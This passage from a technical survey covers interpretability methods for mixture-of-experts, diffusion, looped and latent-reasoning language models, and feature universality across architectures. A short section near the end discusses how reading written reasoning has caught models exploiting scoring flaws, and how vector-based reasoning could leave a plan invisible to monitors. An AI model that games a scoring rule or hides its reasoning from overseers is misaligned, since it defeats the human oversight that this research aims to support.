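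The signal that the probe read also explained little of the effect. Altering Δ in the selected Mamba-2 heads changed the prediction error by at most 0.16 nats (a unit of log-probability), while silencing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In the original Mamba, where every channel has its own Δ, altering Δ in the selected channels had a large effect on predictions near the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing one Δ across a head causes the difference, but the models also differ in other ways. The researchers recommend choosing a second set of units by a different rule and silencing the units that the two sets don't share. This took only two extra runs in their experiments.

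## Mixture-of-experts models and the effect of routing

Besides handling memory differently from the standard transformer, the hybrids Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3.5 use a mixture of experts (MoE). In an MoE model, a change in one layer can alter which experts run in later ones, a problem that Barez and colleagues noted for patching.

### What the router computes

For a token with vector x, the router in an MoE layer gives every expert i a score s_i and picks the set A of the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output y is a weighted sum:

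g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_(j∈A) exp(s_j)

y = Σ_(i∈A) g_i E_i(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is its weight. Some models apply the softmax before picking the experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs the two with the highest scores. The scores are 2, 1.5, 1.4 and −1, so experts 1 and 2 run, with weights 0.62 and 0.38. If their outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer adds (0.62, 0.38) to the residual stream. Now a patch in an earlier layer raises expert 3's score to 1.6 and leaves the other scores and the experts' outputs unchanged. Experts 1 and 3 run instead, with weights 0.60 and 0.40. If expert 3's output is (0, −1), the layer adds (0.60, −0.40), so raising one score by 0.2 has changed the sign of the second number.

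A mixture-of-experts layer requires no change to attention and adds its output to the residual stream in the usual way. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs can therefore be applied to the stream without modification, as Goodfire and the Qwen team did with their SAEs.

### A patch that changes the route

Patching is harder to interpret in an MoE model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) distinguishes a component's direct effect on one other component from its total effect, which includes everything that happens downstream when researchers change it. In an MoE model, the total effect includes any switch to different experts. In the example, the switch accounts for the entire effect, because the layer's output would not have changed if it had kept using experts 1 and 2.

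Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how often such switches occur in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which pick eight experts per layer from 256 and 128 respectively. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in each of two or three layers. This changed which experts were chosen in at least one other layer in 91.5% of trials on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma. They swapped experts rather than patching the residual stream, so the rates for ordinary patching could be higher or lower.

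An experimenter can separate the two effects by freezing the routes:

1. Run the original prompt and record which experts each layer picks.
2. Apply the patch and let the routers choose freely. The change in the output is the total effect.
3. Apply the patch again, but force the later layers to use the recorded experts.
4. Subtract the third result from the second to estimate the effect of switching experts.

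Xu and colleagues did this on 24 questions per model, measuring the change in the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest rival:

| Average size, in logits | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect with free routing | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Effect with frozen routing | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Difference between the two, trial by trial | 0.058 | 0.123 |

Freezing the routing preserved over 90% of the average effect (first two rows), but individual results changed a good deal, by more than half the size of the average effect in Qwen (last row). Switching experts must have strengthened some effects and weakened others, so routing would look unimportant to a researcher who compared only the averages.

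Freezing also showed why gradient estimates of a patch's effect, like those that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used on Mamba, go wrong in MoE models. If t moves gradually from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit) and f(t) is the logit difference, then

f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + Σ jumps

where a jump occurs whenever one expert replaces another. Gradients can recover the integral but not the jumps. With routes frozen, the average error of a method using gradients and second derivatives at five points fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 on Qwen, and from 0.122 to 0.001 on Gemma. Sampling twenty points instead of five, with free routing, barely helped.

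Xu and colleagues reduced the error by 60 to 63% on Qwen and 22 to 47% on Gemma by also estimating which experts later layers would use. For now, their correction takes more computation than running the edited model, so it is more useful for explaining the failure than for fixing it.

### What freezing hides

If a model acts on a piece of information by sending the token to a different expert, freezing the routes removes the mechanism the researcher is looking for. Frozen experts also have to process activations that the router might never have sent them. In Xu and colleagues' version, the weights g_i could still change, so the router still had some influence on the "frozen" run.

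*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) isolates the router further by recomputing a single router's choice after weakening one of its inputs, without passing the new choice on to later layers. This shows what the router responds to, but not whether the new choice would affect the model's answer.

The reverse experiment changes the routing and leaves the other inputs alone. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) did this with nine MoE models that judged whether a step in a worked solution was correct. It used 290 pairs of solutions, in which the tested step was correct in one solution and wrong in the other. Probes on the router scores distinguished correct steps from wrong ones in eight of the models, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. Replacing the router scores in every MoE layer with those from the other solution shifted the judgement in all nine models, and by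 more than random changes of the same size did.

Replacing router scores could move each judgement towards the other solution's label just by making the model less confident, so the shift doesn't establish that the routing carries the model's judgement. To test this, Du and colleagues kept the solution being judged the same and compared router scores taken from a correct step and a wrong step in another problem. Which step the scores came from made a detectable difference in only one of the nine models, even when they replaced the scores in every MoE layer. When they replaced the residual stream in a single layer instead, the source made a difference in eight. So a probe can succeed on routing, and an intervention on routing can change the answer, even when the routing doesn't pass on the information the probe reads. This doesn't show that routing is unimportant in general, because a residual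 vector contains far more information than a set of router scores.

### How many paths there are

A layer that activates two of its four experts has six possible pairs, and three such layers have 6³ = 216 possible routes. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 activates 8 of 256 experts in each of 40 layers, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets per layer and roughly 10⁵⁸⁴ possible routes for one token. Almost none of these routes will ever occur, and there is no need to list them.

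The number of possible connections is more relevant to circuit discovery. A model with 40 ordinary feed-forward layers has 780 pairs of layers. Replacing each layer with 256 experts raises this to about 51 million pairs of experts in different layers. A single token uses only about 50,000 of these pairs, but different tokens use different pairs, so a circuit found on a few prompts may leave out experts that the model uses for the same task when the prompt is reworded.

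Testing the experts one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues added up the measured effects of single swaps to predict which of 32 candidate combinations would matter most. On average, this method found 69% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen and 77% in Gemma. The combinations it missed depended on how the swaps interacted.

### Less superposition in small models

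Experts might make up for some of this difficulty if they were easier to interpret than neurons. They may be, because two features that never go to the same expert can't interfere with each other inside an expert, so the network has less need to store them as overlapping directions.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy models that compressed and then rebuilt 100 artificial features. The dense model had 20 hidden dimensions. The MoE models divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Chaudhari and colleagues measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, ‖W‖²/m, where m is the number of hidden dimensions and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to this sum. For an MoE model, they averaged this measure over the experts, weighted by how often each was active.

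The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. The dense model also rebuilt the features more accurately at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their abstract that having fewer features per dimension need not sacrifice performance. They use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition, which does not guarantee that any single neuron has one meaning. In a further test with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically. The models had no attention, and their features were independent of one another, unlike the features of language.

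### Neurons and experts in twelve language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from a limited number of neurons. If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely. Probes on MoE experts were often nearly as good with one neuron as with many, while probes on dense models needed more. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. OLMoE, with 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, also showed this advantage over the dense OLMo-7B, so total size probably doesn't explain the result.

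However, the comparison favours MoE models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result across all layers, and for MoE models across all experts as well, which gives MoE models more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the router may already have separated many of the concept's examples from other tokens. If 90% of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. The filtering could therefore inflate scores unless the researchers rebalanced the examples afterwards.

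Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as the unit of analysis. A router can select an expert whose output is close to zero, so they measured an expert's activity by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, g_i‖E_i(x)‖. A language model described each expert from the 20 passages where it was most active, and another judged whether new passages fitted the description. Most experts scored above 0.8 on this test. One in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 completes the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

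To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts on which a given expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to that word in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert. The control is more informative, because the same experts did not run at all on 80% of prompts written for other experts. These tests measure each expert's contribution without changing anything in the model, although Herbst and colleagues call the results causal evidence.

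*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) intervened on individual experts. Disabling one expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was among the largest effects the paper reports, so most experts probably matter less on any one prompt.

### Tokens or meanings

The idea that experts have recognisable functions conflicts with earlier research. *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that mostly found experts responding to particular tokens, such as special characters or auxiliary verbs, with no coherent pattern by topic. The models in those studies had between 8 and 32 experts per layer. Other researchers had reported experts for broad domains such as code.

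Olson and colleagues tested whether routing follows meaning by using words with more than one sense. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences containing the same word and asked DeepSeek R1 and two Mixtral models to define it. Because the word was the same in both sentences, a difference in routing had to come from context. They scored the overlap between the two sets of experts as

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

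where "expected" is the overlap from random choice. R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, so random sets share 0.25 on average, and six shared experts give a score of (6 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.74.

All three models used more similar experts when the word had the same sense, and the difference was largest in R1. Routing therefore depends on more than the token. This is consistent with the earlier findings, since a router can respond strongly to the token and then adjust for its context. The larger difference in R1 may be due to scale, but R1 also differs from the Mixtral models in its training and number of experts.

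The further claim that R1 has experts for styles of reasoning has weaker support. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on text from one simulated laboratory task and found an entry active on "Wait", "probably" and "attempt". The same few experts repeatedly handled these tokens. But three of those experts were also among those most associated with words like "reactor" and "microscope", so they may simply have been active throughout the text.

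Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in tokens or domains. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. The difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence of narrow roles. Part of the increase comes from the measure itself, because dividing categories more finely can only increase this kind of distance.

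### Splitting dictionary entries among experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoided choosing categories in advance. They trained SAEs on the output of an MoE layer and used the fact that this output is a sum. If w_i is the encoder's weight vector for entry i and b_i is its offset, the strength of an active entry is

z_i = Σ_(j∈A) g_j (w_i · E_j(x)) + b_i

Each term belongs to one expert, so researchers can divide the entry's strength exactly among the experts. If three experts contribute 3, 1 and 1, their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. Zhuo and colleagues left out negative contributions and averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens.

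They applied this to layers 4, 30 and 46 of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million dictionary entries per layer. An expert dominates an entry if its average share is at least 20%. In the three layers, 57.4%, 62.1% and 56.7% of the entries had exactly one dominant expert. The router's weights alone can't explain this, because at layer 30 the expert with the largest weight received 23% of the total weight on average, while the largest contributor to an entry supplied 51%.

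A share of 20% is far above the 0.8% that each of the 128 experts would have if all contributed equally, but an entry with one dominant expert could still get most of its strength from many others. Some of the concentration might also come from the method, because an SAE trained on the sum of several experts' outputs may learn directions typical of each expert whether or not they are meaningful. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model, as Heap and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs, would test this.

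The descriptions suggest that some experts specialize in particular subjects. GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7% of the entries sampled from expert 50 at layer 30 concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of those from other experts. Expert 57 covered front-end web code and expert 1 covered geometry. When GPT-5.5 grouped all 128 experts, 28 fell under computing and 21 under the form of text, such as punctuation and document structure.

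Zhuo and colleagues' results also help explain why studies of tokens and studies of meaning disagree. The tokens most often routed to expert 72 are words like "the", "and" and "of", which suggest no topic. But the expert's dictionary entries are mostly about algorithms and about exercise and health. One entry is active only on the "<=" in a binary search, and a count of tokens would record only the symbol, not the context.

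Expert 72 also shows that an expert can have unrelated functions, much like a polysemantic neuron. At layer 30, the average expert dominates about 9,000 entries. A label such as "Java" is useful for deciding where to look, but it can't replace the features inside the expert. Zhuo and colleagues studied one model and did not determine whether removing an expert mainly affects the entries it dominates.

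### Models built to be readable

Some designers use routing to make a model interpretable from the start. Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, greatly increases the number of experts and builds sparse dictionary learning into training, so people can edit the model's capabilities by switching experts on or off.

In a standard MoE layer, every active expert adds to every entry of the residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), each expert reads the whole vector but writes to a single entry, which no other expert in that layer can change. The layer has 768 experts, one for each entry, and 38 of them run on each token.

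Mankash and colleagues trained two 19-layer models of each kind on 10 billion tokens. To measure readability, a language model described an entry of the layer's output from some of its most active passages and then scored the description on others. The researchers corrected for vague descriptions with

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

where r is the score for the entry's own description and q is the score for a description borrowed from another entry.

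| Model | Prediction loss (nats; lower is better) | Specificity of entries | Specificity of SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Wide experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Standard MoE | 2.220 | 0.268 | – |

The standard MoE model had the least readable entries, no more readable than those of a randomly rotated copy. This is compatible with the findings of Herbst and colleagues, who studied neurons inside the experts, before the layer adds the experts' outputs together.

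The wide-experts model was more readable but performed clearly worse than the standard MoE model. Its loss corresponds to a perplexity of 11.2, compared with 9.2 for the standard model, although the standard model also had a third more parameters and used about 3% more computation. The wide-experts model did slightly better than the dense one at similar computation, but required storing more than twice as many parameters.

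In one demonstration, adding fixed values to seven entries made the wide-experts model begin a refusal to all 100 test requests about building explosives. The same procedure had no effect on the dense model. Mankash and colleagues checked only the next token, which was usually "not", so they don't know whether the model would have completed the refusal.

The wide-experts model's entries were slightly more readable than the features of an SAE trained on the dense model, but the difference was within the margin of error. Most developers would want a comparison with an SAE trained on a standard MoE model, which predicts text much better, but Mankash and colleagues did not train one.

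## Diffusion and looped models, which compute in many passes

The circuit for indirect objects explains why GPT-2 gives "Rebecca" a higher score than "Mark" at one position, after one forward pass. Most circuit work likewise explains a single list of next-token scores that a model computes from a fixed text.

Ordinary language models already strain this assumption when they reason in writing, because the final answer then depends on hundreds of passes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) notes that such reasoning unfolds over time, while analyses are mostly static. In its experiments, copying the outputs of attention heads from a run with written reasoning into a run without it moved the second run's behaviour towards that of the first. Still, each pass of an ordinary model adds one word in order, so researchers know where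 to divide the computation. Diffusion and looped models lack such obvious divisions, even when they consist of transformer layers.

### What a diffusion language model outputs

A diffusion language model starts with a row of mask tokens where the response will go. In each pass it predicts all the masked positions at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. It repeats this until no masks remain. To train it, developers hide a random share t of the tokens in real text and minimise the average of

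(1/t) Σ_(i masked) −log p(x_i | x_t)

where x_t is the partly masked text and p is the probability the model gives to the true token x_i.

A researcher could explain the probability of one word at one position in one pass, the choice of which position to fill next, or the finished text. A patch in one pass can change the finished text without changing the model's top guess at either of two remaining blanks in that pass. Suppose the model gives "not" a probability of 80% in one blank and "safe" a probability of 70% in the other. If a patch lowers the 80% to 60%, the model fills in "safe" first, and its next pass predicts the other blank with "safe" already in the text. Rerouting in mixture-of-experts models causes a similar problem, and a similar remedy should help here, namely rerunning the patch with the original filling order.

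Activations also have to be labelled with the step they come from. In an ordinary language model, positions don't attend to later ones, so the activations at a position stay the same as the text grows. In these diffusion models, positions attend in both directions and every pass recomputes all of them, so a feature can change meaning between steps. At a masked position, a direction for "number" can only mean that the model predicts a number there. Once the position contains "7", the same direction may describe the token itself.

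### DLM-Scope

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary ones for comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers inserted the SAEs into the residual stream at six layers of each model, from layer 1 to layer 27 or 30, with about 16,000 dictionary entries per layer. For the diffusion models, they trained one set of SAEs on masked positions and another on unmasked ones.

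Replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes the model's predictions worse. In the early layers of the diffusion models, it sometimes improved predictions when few SAE entries were active, an effect that was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models. This improvement doesn't clearly count in the SAEs' favour, because a reconstruction is supposed to preserve the model's behaviour, and better predictions are still a change in that behaviour.

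For steering, Wang and colleagues added an entry's direction at every one of 30 denoising steps. Their score is C + 0.3P, where C is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the concept and P is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of fluency:

| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream, SAE from masked positions | Dream, SAE from unmasked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
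| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream did better than Qwen at every layer except 14. The paper describes the advantage in deep layers as typically two- to tenfold, but for this pair it is 1.6-fold at layer 23, and a ratio is not meaningful at layer 27 because Qwen's score is negative. Dream's advantage may come from repetition rather than from better features, since steering could be applied to the same position 30 times.

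One experiment changed only the order in which Dream filled in its answers to 800 school mathematics questions. It got 8% right with a random order. Filling in the highest-confidence positions first raised this to 56% or 59%, depending on the measure of confidence. The weights were the same each time, so no circuit within a single pass could explain the difference by itself.

Wang and colleagues then tracked which dictionary entries were most active at each position. With the confidence-based orders, the entries at masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled. Those in deep layers kept changing even after the model had fixed the token. With the random order, the entries changed less. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help predict accuracy, but three orders are too few to show that. They measured only which entries were active, so they did not test the concern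 that an entry's meaning may change between steps.

SAEs trained on the base version of Dream also worked about as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at layer 27.

### SAEs on an image generator

Image generators use diffusion too, usually starting from random noise rather than masks. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter transformer that turns text prompts into images. The standard recipe failed at first, with more than 99% of the dictionary entries never becoming active. The SAEs could still explain over 60% of the variance because a few dozen directions in the residual stream contained most of it, and the few active entries represented those directions.

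The solution was to rescale the activations before training so that every direction varied by a similar amount. This cut the share of dead entries to below 30%.

A vision-language model described the entries from image regions where they were active, and these descriptions predicted new cases better than descriptions of most single neurons did. Steering worked only within narrow limits. Steering with an entry for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five of seven steps because steering all of them left visible flaws, whereas steering Dream at every step worked. They trained their dictionaries on activations from single-step generation, where the input is pure noise, so the dictionaries can't show how features develop as an image takes shape.

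### Lenses on looped models

A looped model applies the same layers several times before it outputs a token, which adds computation without adding parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini is a recent looped model. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that looping helps with reasoning tasks much more than with memorisation.

Researchers have mostly studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two opening layers, a core of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. The core computes

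s_k = R(s_(k−1), e)

where s_k is the state after k repetitions, s_0 is random noise, and e is the prompt as encoded by the opening layers. The core receives e again at every repetition.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step reasoning inside Huginn using the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes a state through the model's last two layers before decoding it. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the state at the fourth core layer as "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as "6", "5" and "1". But at the first core layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits and the coda lens returned words such as "answer". Using only one lens at one layer could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

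If Huginn solved 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the answer, 7. Lu and colleagues tested 67 questions of this kind that the model had answered correctly, and found that both numbers rose together, with the final answer usually ahead in the early repetitions. Extra repetitions also helped much less than written reasoning. Increasing the repetitions from 4 to 32 raised Huginn's score on school mathematics from 3.1% to 4.9%, while it scored at least 25% when it wrote out its steps.

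The lenses may disagree because of how loops settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many of the looped models it studied, each layer in the cycle converges to its own fixed point, so the state keeps cycling through these points instead of settling at one. A lens that works at one layer's fixed point may therefore not work at the next layer's. Fixed points, which researchers used to explain small recurrent networks in 2013, are also useful for describing these looped models.

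Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, got more informative results from these models by treating each application of a layer as a separate "virtual" layer. They applied the Jacobian lens, which they also used on Mamba's state, to Huginn with 16 repetitions and to Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs all 48 of its layers four times. A single lens aimed at the end of the computation failed, returning only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop worked. On a riddle about the currency of a country "shaped like a boot", they returned words for footwear in the first loop and "Italy" from the second onward.

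None of the fitted linear maps could carry the concept "Italy" from one loop to the next, although it was present in both. Ouro's developers trained the model to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its results into the form needed for that prediction, and the next loop computes the concept again.

Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the prompt, so its state is not a long-term memory like Mamba's. A lens worked only within about two repetitions of its target, but "Tokyo" was readable throughout the computation with enough lenses. To test whether the state was storing the answer, Wang and Reid removed the prompt encoding e from the eighth repetition onwards. The answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to chance. When they substituted the encoding of another prompt, the output followed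 the new prompt in all 30 trials.

These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' negative finding. Huginn's states contain readable concepts, but Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro" to a version of the boot riddle, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its states at any depth.

### Edits that later loops undo

Wang and Reid also swapped one concept for another partway through a problem and checked whether the answer changed to match. In an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, this worked in 42% of trials. In Ouro, it worked in 38% of trials when they held the swap in place through loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when they edited loop 2 alone. When the edit to loop 2 failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 as later loops restored the original. Editing only loop 4 worked in 25% of trials, because the original answer was too well established by then.

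Deletion can mislead for the same reason. Removing one concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 answers correct, which by itself would suggest that the loop hardly matters. But when Wang and Reid removed ten directions there, only 6 answers stayed correct. Removing ten random directions did little harm in any of the models.

The comparison covers one model of each type, and the models differ in size and training as well as in how they loop. Still, lenses fitted separately at different repetitions of Huginn's loop were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.9991), so researchers may need to fit only one lens for the whole loop.

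### Vectors in place of written steps

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, reasons without writing out its intermediate steps. An ordinary model turns its final-layer vector into a token and takes that token as its next input. Coconut uses the vector as the next input instead, for a fixed number of steps, and then answers in words. Developers train it on written solutions, replacing one written step at a time with a vector. CODI, a related model, learns by matching a version of itself that reasons in writing.

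The vectors may be placeholders. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) proposes to test this by disturbing them and seeing whether the answer changes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut the sequence short instead. On two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. On one set, a small Coconut model scored 98%, compared with 76% for a model trained to answer directly. But the advantage disappeared when one model learned from the same data to answer both with the vectors and directly, so it probably came from training. These results cast doubt on earlier researchers' argument that the vectors carry out a parallel search on these puzzles.

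On arithmetic problems the vectors did matter, and the logit lens could decode them. In one problem, the model had to calculate the total time someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Successive vectors in Coconut decoded to 30, 40 and 70. When they also counted numbers from the question, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution among the ten top-ranked tokens for 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. They found one for 24 to 36% of incorrectly answered problems, and found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8% of the time.

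They also developed a check that needs no known solution. If a vector represents 10 × 3, changing the 10 in the question to 12 should change the decoded number from 30 to 36. With a small Coconut model, 67% of correct answers had a full chain of steps that passed every such check. The rate was up to 49 percentage points lower when they built Coconut on a larger model.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that decoding a number doesn't show that the model uses it. Other work gives more direct evidence. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found that a model solving three-step problems stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the early vectors influence the answer most, and that adjusting vectors along directions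 found by probes improved accuracy without retraining.

### Losing the text that could check the method

People can monitor a model that reasons in writing by reading what it writes. The text doesn't always accurately describe the computation, but it has helped researchers catch models exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. If developers replace written reasoning with vectors or loops, the main way to see how a model reached its answer will be through methods that examine its internals.

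Those methods would also be harder to check. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could measure how often their decoding succeeded because every problem came with a written solution and both models had learned from such solutions. They warn that the vectors may be readable only because of that training. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the start might never form steps that correspond to words. Wang and Reid add that the Jacobian lens cannot detect anything that isn't influencing the next token, so it could miss a plan the model will use only later.

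A forum post, *latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, takes the opposite view. It argues that written reasoning will stop being a reliable guide as models grow, and that vectors will be easier to interpret because each one compresses a whole thought. There would certainly be fewer things to read, but a vector can contain much more than a word, and the amount varies between models. In three of the four models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded, ten tokens typically accounted for at least 90% of the probability. In the fourth, the larger CODI model, it took 5,000 tokens.

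## Whether different networks learn the same features and circuits

Researchers have found interpretable features in convolutional, recurrent, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models, but they usually had to start again with each type of model. They could skip much of that work if different networks learn similar features and circuits, which is known as the universality hypothesis.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of this hypothesis. The strong version holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. The weak version holds that there are common principles, but each network implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary way. If the strong version is true, researchers who find a circuit in a transformer can expect to find it in Mamba too. If only the weak version is true, they know what sort of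 thing to look for but still have to analyse Mamba.

Interpretability methods can carry over between networks that learn different features and circuits. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could work well on two networks with no features in common. Even networks that share features could compute them with different parts, so a circuit found in one might not carry over to the other.

### Matching units and comparing whole layers

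Neuron 7 in one network has nothing to do with neuron 7 in another, even if the two differ only in their random seed. Researchers therefore run both networks on the same text and pair up units that behave alike. The score for unit i in the first network is

ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, w_j)

where v_i lists the unit's activations on every token, w_j does the same for unit j in the second network, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in exact proportion. Taking the maximum makes this a generous score. Among hundreds of thousands of candidates, some will correlate with unit i by luck, so the score means little without a baseline.

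*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Gurnee and colleagues in which only 1 to 5% of individual neurons were universal across GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers instead. Put one network's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input, and the other's in Y, and subtract the average from each column. Then

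CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each layer had a single neuron, it would be the squared correlation between the two. Rotating either activation space leaves it unchanged, and the layers can have different sizes, so CKA can compare any two architectures.

However, CKA depends heavily on the features that vary most. Suppose one network represents a text's language and its sentiment, which are unrelated, along two perpendicular directions, and language varies ten times as much as sentiment. A second network represents language the same way but has an unrelated feature in place of sentiment. Their CKA is 0.9999, although they share only one of two features. Now suppose the second network represents both language and sentiment, but sentiment varies ten times as much as language. The CKA falls to 0.02,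 although the networks share both features.

### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues made the most careful comparison between architectures. They compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models, ran the models on a million tokens, and looked for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature.

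The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. To interpret this number, Wang and colleagues repeated the matching in two easier cases:

| Pythia's entries matched with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | SAE training | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia trained from another seed | SAE training and model training | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

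The 0.74 is 0.26 below a perfect match. Changing only the SAE accounts for 0.19 of that gap, which fits the earlier evidence that SAEs depend on their random seed. Retraining the model adds another 0.05, and changing the architecture adds only 0.02. More than 30% of Pythia's entries had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matching raw neurons in Pythia's feed-forward layers with their nearest equivalent in Mamba showed almost no similarity, so SAEs made the comparison possible.

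Matched entries also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so an entry from Pythia's layer 4 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 8. When the researchers repeated the experiment on RWKV, they got similar results with slightly lower correlations. They think the lower correlations may be due to how they trained the SAEs.

The best matches were mostly simple entries that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. Entries that GPT-4o rated more complex had lower correlations, both between architectures and between seeds. Many pairs with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. Most entries with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

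Agreement about simple tokens is the least surprising kind, because any language model has to represent the token it has just read. Heap and colleagues found readable entries of this sort even in transformers with random weights, and Wang and colleagues did not include an untrained network among their baselines. Mamba also had an advantage in the matching because it has twice as many layers, which gave each Pythia entry about 590,000 possible partners, compared with about 295,000 in the second Pythia. The real drop from changing the architecture may therefore be somewhat more than 0.02, but it would have to be many times larger to show that Mamba and Pythia have mostly different features.

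In 2024, Lan and colleagues matched SAE features across pairs of transformer language models by correlation. They then tested whether the matched features were also arranged similarly in relation to one another, and reported significant similarity.

### A claim of 99.98% alignment

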